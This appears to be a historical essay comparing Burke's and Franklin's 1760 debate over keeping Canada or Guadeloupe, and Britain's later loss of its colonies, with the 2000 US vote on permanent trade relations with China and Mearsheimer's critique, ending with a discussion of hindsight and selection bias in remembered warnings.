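Franklin agreed with Burke that the colonies would grow. Their population was doubling every twenty-five years, and he expected it to exceed Britain's within another century. But he welcomed this, because he thought the colonists would remain farmers and buy manufactured goods from Britain. Factories need poor people who will work for low wages, and nobody with enough land to feed a family has to do that. If Britain confined the colonists to the coast, land would run short and they would turn to manufacturing sooner, which could help make them the rival Burke feared.

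The same growth would also enlarge Britain. A larger American market would give British manufacturers more work, and the added Atlantic trade would require more ships and sailors. Franklin thought this would continue for centuries, until perhaps a hundred million people filled the land east of the Mississippi. At his own growth rate, however, the colonies would reach a hundred million in about 150 years, since they had about 1.6 million people in 1760 and he expected that number to double every twenty-five years.

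He mocked the idea of holding the colonies back. He imagined the colonists humbly asking Britain to leave the French in Canada, for fear that they might otherwise grow and become independent. Britain would reply that they really wanted their land to rise in value and French neighbours to give them military practice for a later rebellion. He also suggested, in the manner of Jonathan Swift, that if Parliament wanted smaller colonies it could order midwives to smother every third or fourth child at birth.

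Franklin argued that the colonies were too divided to seek independence together. They had separate governments, laws and interests, and had failed to unite even when the French and their Indian allies were attacking them. The colonies had also rejected a plan of union that he helped draw up in 1754. In *Essays of Benjamin Franklin*, he pointed out that Spain had kept nearly ten rebellious provinces only because they did not unite. He added that hostile foreign neighbours would make a revolt easier by supplying or sheltering rebels.

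He allowed one exception, that severe oppression might drive the colonies together. In arguing against forts, he had said that the safety of the colonies should not depend on the wisdom of future governments, yet his promise of loyalty depended on those governments treating the colonists well. In 1765 Parliament imposed the Stamp Act, a tax on printed paper in the colonies, and nine of them sent delegates to a joint congress to oppose it.

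Franklin seems to have believed what he wrote. In *Benjamin Franklin to Lord Kames, January 1760*, written sixteen years before he signed the Declaration of Independence, he told a Scottish friend that the foundations of the British Empire's future greatness lay in America and that he was "by no means for restoring Canada". He joked that his friend must think him a mad prophet.

### What the government did with the warning

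Bumsted (1986) argues in *The 'Canada-Guadeloupe' Debate and the Origins of the Grenville Programme for America* that Franklin's reply spread the warning it was meant to refute. Earlier agents for the colonies had also brought up independence, denied that anyone wanted it, and presented their own policy as the way to prevent it. But predictions of a break had mostly appeared in private papers and occasional tracts. Franklin discussed the subject for many pages, whereas Burke had given it a few lines.

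Burke answered with a second pamphlet, devoted almost entirely to arguing that only the French could stop the Americans from soon declaring independence. Another writer accused Franklin of bringing up independence to hide how weak the case for keeping Canada was. William Beckford, a London merchant and ally of Pitt, dismissed the fear of independence as a "Bugbear" but still spent many pages refuting it.

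By the spring of 1761 the argument had reached powerful people. The Duke of Bedford wrote to Newcastle that having the French nearby might be the best security for the colonies' dependence on Britain. Lord Morton, writing to another senior politician, thought the answer was obviously to divide the new land into small provinces, whose jealousy of one another would keep them all dependent. Franklin expected disunion to continue without such a measure.

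Bedford did not get his way, even though he later became Britain's chief negotiator. By then the Earl of Bute was running the government for George III, and both men badly wanted peace. The French were more willing to give up land in North America than anything else, and they wanted their sugar islands back. Under the settlement of 1763, Britain received Canada and the rest of the mainland east of the Mississippi, apart from New Orleans. France recovered Guadeloupe and Martinique, and kept two small islands off Newfoundland and fishing rights there. Spain gave up Florida to recover Havana.

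France also debated which territory to give up. Dewar (2010), in *Canada or Guadeloupe?*, finds that writers in both countries weighed wealth and security, and that the two empires differed in degree rather than in kind. The exchange therefore suited both governments, giving France its sugar trade and Britain a safer frontier.

Early historians, including George Louis Beer in 1907, thought the dispute had an important influence on the peace. Lewis Namier and others later disagreed. Bumsted sides with them on this point and calls the match between the pamphleteers' demands and the final terms a coincidence. The government saw North America mainly in strategic terms and took what its enemies would surrender. It then hired writers to promote the treaty by praising the future American market, and pamphlets for the peace outnumbered those against it by more than three to one.

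Britain's choice of Canada does not fit a simple theory of early gains. If Burke's figures were right, Guadeloupe offered more money at once and less danger later, so both a short-sighted and a far-sighted government should have preferred it. Britain chose Canada because it also wanted a quick peace and an end to frontier wars. These were early gains too, but Burke left them out when he compared sugar with furs.

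### Whether the French had kept the colonies loyal

Many people in England later decided that Burke had been right. According to a note printed with Franklin's pamphlet in his collected *Essays*, it was a very common opinion that the Americans would never have revolted if France had kept Canada. The note disputes this and lists what a French Canada could have given the rebels, from weapons and loans to a refuge if they lost. It argues that colonists could have turned to France as soon as they disliked Britain more than they feared the French.

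France came to the rebels' aid in 1778 from across the Atlantic. Had it still held Quebec, a nearer base might have made that help more effective, or French soldiers on the frontier might have kept the colonists loyal to Britain for another generation. Historians have to judge between these possibilities from what people said and did after the French were gone. In a 1950 article, Lawrence Henry Gipson treated the revolution as an aftermath of the war that had removed the French.

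The peace may have led to the revolt in another way. Bumsted argues that the pamphlet campaign committed the government to an active American policy. Pamphleteers had told the public that Britain had fought the war for the colonies and that the peace was worth having because of them, so taxpayers would expect something in return, and the colonies would have to help pay for their own defence. George Grenville, who succeeded Bute in 1763, replaced half a century of loose management with a deliberate programme that included the Stamp Act.

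Bumsted also thinks the fear of independence encouraged tighter control. People who considered Canada worth the risk would naturally try to reduce that risk through new colonial policy. Like other preventive action, this control may have hastened the conflict. Ministers believed the warning enough to want a firmer hold on the colonies but not enough to give up Canada, which may have been worse than believing it fully or not at all.

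Nobody in the debate predicted the timing correctly, though Burke came closest. Bumsted reads Franklin's figures as implying that Britain had at most a century before the colonies became too powerful, but the fighting began twelve years after the peace. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a loss a century away counts for less than 1% of its full value, while a loss twelve years away counts for about 56%. A minister who believed Franklin's timetable could therefore accept that the colonies would leave one day and still ignore the loss.

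Britain lost thirteen colonies and a costly war, but it was not ruined. It soon traded heavily with the new country and remained a great power for well over a century. Burke had foreseen the separation, but not how much Britain could still gain from its former colonists.

### Opening trade with China

In 2000 the United States Congress considered giving China permanent normal trade relations, the low tariffs that most countries already received. Chinese goods had received these tariffs since 1980, but the arrangement had to be renewed every year, so importers could not be certain it would last. The House of Representatives approved the permanent terms by 237 votes to 197 in May, and the Senate followed in September. China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules for most international trade, in December 2001.

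The early gain came from China's promises to cut its tariffs and open industries such as farming, banking and telecommunications to foreign companies, while the United States had to offer little new access to its own market. President Bill Clinton also argued that China would join the WTO whatever Congress did. If Congress refused, European and Asian companies would benefit from China's promises and American ones might not. The carmakers that traded technology for a place in the Chinese market faced a similar choice.

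Supporters also hoped that trade would make China freer and friendlier, and so help to create a partner for the United States, though this was less certain. Clinton said that membership would expose China to economic freedom, and that people with more freedom to trade and communicate would expect more say in how they were governed. He admitted that the United States could influence China's path but not control it.

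The political scientist John Mearsheimer thought this hope rested on a misunderstanding of how powerful states behave. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argued that if China kept growing, it would try to dominate Asia, as the United States had dominated the Americas, and that China's neighbours and Washington would try to stop it. In his view, China's form of government would make little difference, because no state can be sure of another's intentions and a state is safest when it is the strongest power in its region. He recommended trying to slow China's growth.

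Mearsheimer's book came out the year after Congress voted, so it cannot have changed any votes. But similar warnings were already in print, including *The Coming Conflict with China* (1997) by the journalists Richard Bernstein and Ross Munro. Opponents of the bill also raised Chinese military power in Congress, alongside human rights and American jobs.

Twenty years later, in his *Foreign Affairs* essay "The Inevitable Rivalry", Mearsheimer called engagement perhaps the worst strategic mistake any country had made in recent history. He argued that American leaders could have set harsher terms for trade and withheld advanced technology. He knew of no comparable case in which a great power had helped a rival of its own size to rise. Britain in 1763 is at least a partial precedent, because it removed the colonies' most dangerous neighbour and those colonies became a country that eventually overtook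 Britain.

### How much could refusal have changed?

Defenders of engagement reply to Mearsheimer that China's growth owed more to its own reforms, which began in 1978, than to a vote in Washington. They also argue that a hostile policy in 2000 would have made China an enemy immediately, only because it might become one later. American consumers and companies also gained from the trade in the meantime, though many factory workers lost their jobs to Chinese competition.

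A warning that China will become a rival is a reason to refuse trade only to the extent that refusing makes the rivalry less likely or less harmful. Suppose a powerful China would inflict a loss of 1,000, and the chance of this is 60% with trade and 50% without it. The expected loss is 600 with trade and 500 without it, so trade adds only 100. A leader could believe the whole warning and still go ahead for a gain of 150. The same reasoning applied to Canada. If the colonies were going to grow strong behind the Appalachian mountains anyway, Britain would have gained little by leaving the French in Quebec.

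Slower growth would mostly have postponed the problem. An economy that grows by 10% a year is 6.7 times as large after twenty years. If trade limits cut the rate to 7%, it takes about 28 years to reach the same size. At a discount rate of 3%, that eight-year delay reduces the weight given to the danger by about a fifth. That reduction could justify the limits, but if the rivalry was inevitable, it is much less than Mearsheimer's word "mistake" suggests. He would reply that relative power matters at every date, and that a China half as large in 2020 would have been easier to deal with then.

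Edelstein's theory would make engagement pragmatic rather than naive. Wolf, in his review for the Modern War Institute, notes that Edelstein builds on earlier work about whether leaders think a rising power's intentions can be changed. Clinton plainly thought China's could be changed, and he also had short-term reasons to trade with China that held even if he was wrong.

Wolf adds that Edelstein takes China's continued rise for granted. The political scientist Thomas Christensen and others have pointed out that it could stall, for instance in the middle-income trap, where a country's wages become too high to compete with poor countries before its industries can compete with rich ones. This uncertainty was even greater in 2000. An American official who expected China to stall would have seen little reason to give up the trade, even if he agreed with Mearsheimer about how a powerful China would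 behave.

Clinton's public speeches don't show whether he was pragmatic or naive. He stressed the hope of reform, but a president seeking votes in Congress would have done so whether he believed in it or not. The British government likewise praised the American market to win support for a peace it wanted for other reasons. Private letters are better evidence, and Bedford's shows that at least one person close to the decision took the danger seriously.

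| | Britain and its colonies | United States and China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public warning | Burke, 1760 | Bernstein and Munro, 1997; Mearsheimer, 2001 |
| Confidence | At first a brief mention of a "risk", then a firm prediction | High, provided that China kept growing |
| Main reply | The colonies will not unite | Trade may change China, and others will trade with it anyway |
| Benefits that prevailed | Peace, a safer frontier and a future market | Access to China's market and cheaper goods |
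| What happened | War after 12 years, then independence | Open rivalry within about two decades, but no war |

Britain could also have acted on its warning more easily than the United States could. It had conquered Canada and could have handed it back in a single treaty. To have much effect, the United States would have had to restrict trade for decades and persuade Europe and Japan to do the same. The American decision is therefore weaker evidence than the British one of whether leaders believed the warning.

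### The warnings people remember

Both warnings are famous partly because of what happened next. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The people he told how the war ended judged that outcome to have been more likely from the start than the people he didn't tell. In the same way, a reader who knows about 1776 will find Burke's few lines more convincing than a reader in 1760 could have.

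Hindsight does not always favour the person who gave the warning. A later editor of Franklin's *The Interest of Great Britain Considered, with Regard to Her Colonies* found it "difficult now to understand" how anyone could have debated such a question, and was not surprised that Franklin's view had prevailed. By then Canada had proved far more valuable than Guadeloupe. The editor judged the choice by the territory Britain gained and overlooked the colonies it lost, while someone who judges it by the American Revolution will overlook the value of Canada.

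People tend to forget warnings that turn out to be wrong. In 1991, when many Americans feared that Japanese industry would overtake their own, George Friedman and Meredith LeBard published *The Coming War with Japan*. The United States went on trading with Japan, Japan's economy stagnated, and the two countries are still allies. Ending that trade because of the book would have meant giving up a real benefit to avoid a war that never came. Few people mention the book when they criticise leaders for ignoring Mearsheimer.

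Ventures that people gave up leave even less evidence. If Britain had returned Canada and the colonies had stayed loyal, historians would have no revolution to explain, and Burke's pamphlet would be a minor document about the sugar trade. A historian who found it could not easily tell whether ministers had feared a future rival or simply wanted the sugar, since either motive would have led to the same choice.

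This can badly distort a collection of historical cases. Suppose that over several centuries founders hear warnings about 200 ventures. The evidence for the warning is strong in 100 cases, and 60% of those ventures would produce a dangerous rival. The evidence is weak in the other 100, and 10% of those would. The founders abandon 80 ventures in the first group and 20 in the second.

The founders go ahead with 20 ventures despite well-founded warnings and 80 despite poor ones. The first group produces 12 dangerous rivals and the second produces 8. A historian who starts from those 20 rivals will find that the founder ignored a warning every time, even though the founders in this example heeded half of all warnings and four-fifths of the well-founded ones.

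In the same example, the people who gave the warnings look less reliable than they were, because founders who listened to good warnings did not go ahead with ventures that would have produced a dangerous rival. Only 20 of the 100 ventures that went ahead produced one. If the founders had gone ahead with all 200, 70 would have done so, or 35%.

Historians can partly correct for this by starting with proposals instead of rivals. They could list the conquests a government thought of keeping or the trade agreements it considered, and find out what it was told about each before it chose. Refusals usually leave a record only if somebody made a formal request, as when an Austrian emperor turned down a railway for fear of revolution. A minister who never raises an idea because he dislikes where it might lead leaves no record. The cases of Canada and China are useful for studying how governments respond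 to a warning when they go ahead anyway, but not for estimating how often a warning stops them.
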